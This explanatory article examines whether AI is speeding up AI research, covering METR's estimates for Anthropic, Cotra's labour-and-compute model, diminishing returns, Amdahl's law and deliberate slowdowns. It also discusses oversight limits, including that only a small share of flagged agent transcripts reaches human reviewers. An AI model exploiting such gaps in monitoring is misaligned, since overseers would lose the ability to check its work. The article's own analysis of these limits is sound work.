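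| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the standard for dramatic acceleration.

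A weaker effect is still plausible. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at models the public can use could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A lasting change in pace looks likely because of the internal models, which outsiders cannot test. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, where models have improved most.

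The claim that AI caused the speed-up is harder to check than the speed-up itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. Some acceleration from AI now seems likely, while a factor of two is plausible but much less certain.

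### When would progress keep accelerating?

A self-improvement loop will keep accelerating only if each gain in ability produces at least as large a proportional gain in the next round, so a faster pace alone does not mean that it will. Suppose research proceeds in six-month rounds and AI's contribution to the first round makes the next model 10 per cent more able. The ratio of each gain to the one before is *k*, as in Yudkowsky's compiler example.

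| Gain in ability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| *k* = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *k* = 1.2 | 10% | 12% | 14.4% | 17.3% |

With a *k* of 0.5, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. With a *k* of 1, ability grows exponentially at a steady rate, and above 1 the rate rises. Progress could continue even if *k* were below 1, because companies also hire people and buy more chips, which would supply the growth that the loop could not sustain.

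METR's result does not establish which case applies, because it compares the average pace before and after October 2025. A single change of pace could be a one-off gain from useful tools or the start of a longer acceleration. If *k* is above 1, the pace should rise again with later models.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. AI ability depends on computing power and on how efficiently methods use it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to contribute three units a year to double the total from two to four.

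Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. She estimates four to nine times for the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff told METR that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The two estimates are close, but hers comes from a model with assumed weights, and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR has found unreliable.

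Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if the condition on *k* holds, and one year of data is too little to tell whether it does.

### Do research gains get harder to find?

The main objection comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. One of his examples is Moore's law. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. An AI that was better at research would also face harder problems, which might cancel out its advantage.

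Progress can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find. By Bloom's figures, there were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took about 15 per cent more effort than the last (1.15^21 is roughly 18). If the same held for AI, each doubling in ability would have to make the whole research process 15 per cent faster to keep the next doubling from taking longer. If it made research 30 per cent faster, each doubling would take about 12 per cent less time than the one before.

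Still, the figure for chips may be too favourable to the loop. Chip designers used ever faster computers, so the work itself may have become more than 15 per cent harder with each doubling. A doubling of an AI's research ability is also harder to define than a doubling of transistors. Thorstad's objection is strong against the assumption that self-improvement must accelerate, but it doesn't establish that acceleration is impossible.

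### The part that does not speed up

*k* can also fall because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of it ten times faster but leaves the other ten days unchanged. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times faster. If AI then makes the first part ten times faster again, the project takes 10.9 days, a further speedup of only about 1.7 times. However fast AI makes that part, the project can never be more than ten times faster than it was originally. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

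Cotra's formula has no such ceiling. With the same computing power, 10,000 times as much labour would make discovery 100 times faster. The difference between the two models is whether better researchers can get by with fewer experiments. They surely can to some extent, by choosing more informative tests or catching a bug before a costly run. But thought can't fully replace a training run whose result nobody can predict, so a ceiling probably exists, even if it is well above today's pace.

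Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists entering knowledge by hand among the main limits on its research. Both expect computing power to matter more as other limits weaken, and OpenAI's data suggest that chips are already scarce. On 7 August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, a model with possibly dangerous hacking skills. The number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but researchers moved other work onto about 85 per cent of the freed chips, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

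Experiments also take time. Small ones can finish in half an hour, as in Chen's study of automated safety research, but a company learns how good its next large model is only after a much longer training run.

People have trouble checking work as quickly as AI produces it. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck. Automated review helps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

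Human judgement is the hardest of these limits to measure. Claude does best where a program can score the result, much as in verified self-training. Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The results are more mixed for choosing a research direction. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time at 129 points where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well. OpenAI likewise reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

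METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against the idea that judgement or checking will soon halt the loop, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting each new model that advances the frontier work on its successors, except on safety, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, so the wait Amodei proposes could be longer than the gap between one model and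 the next.
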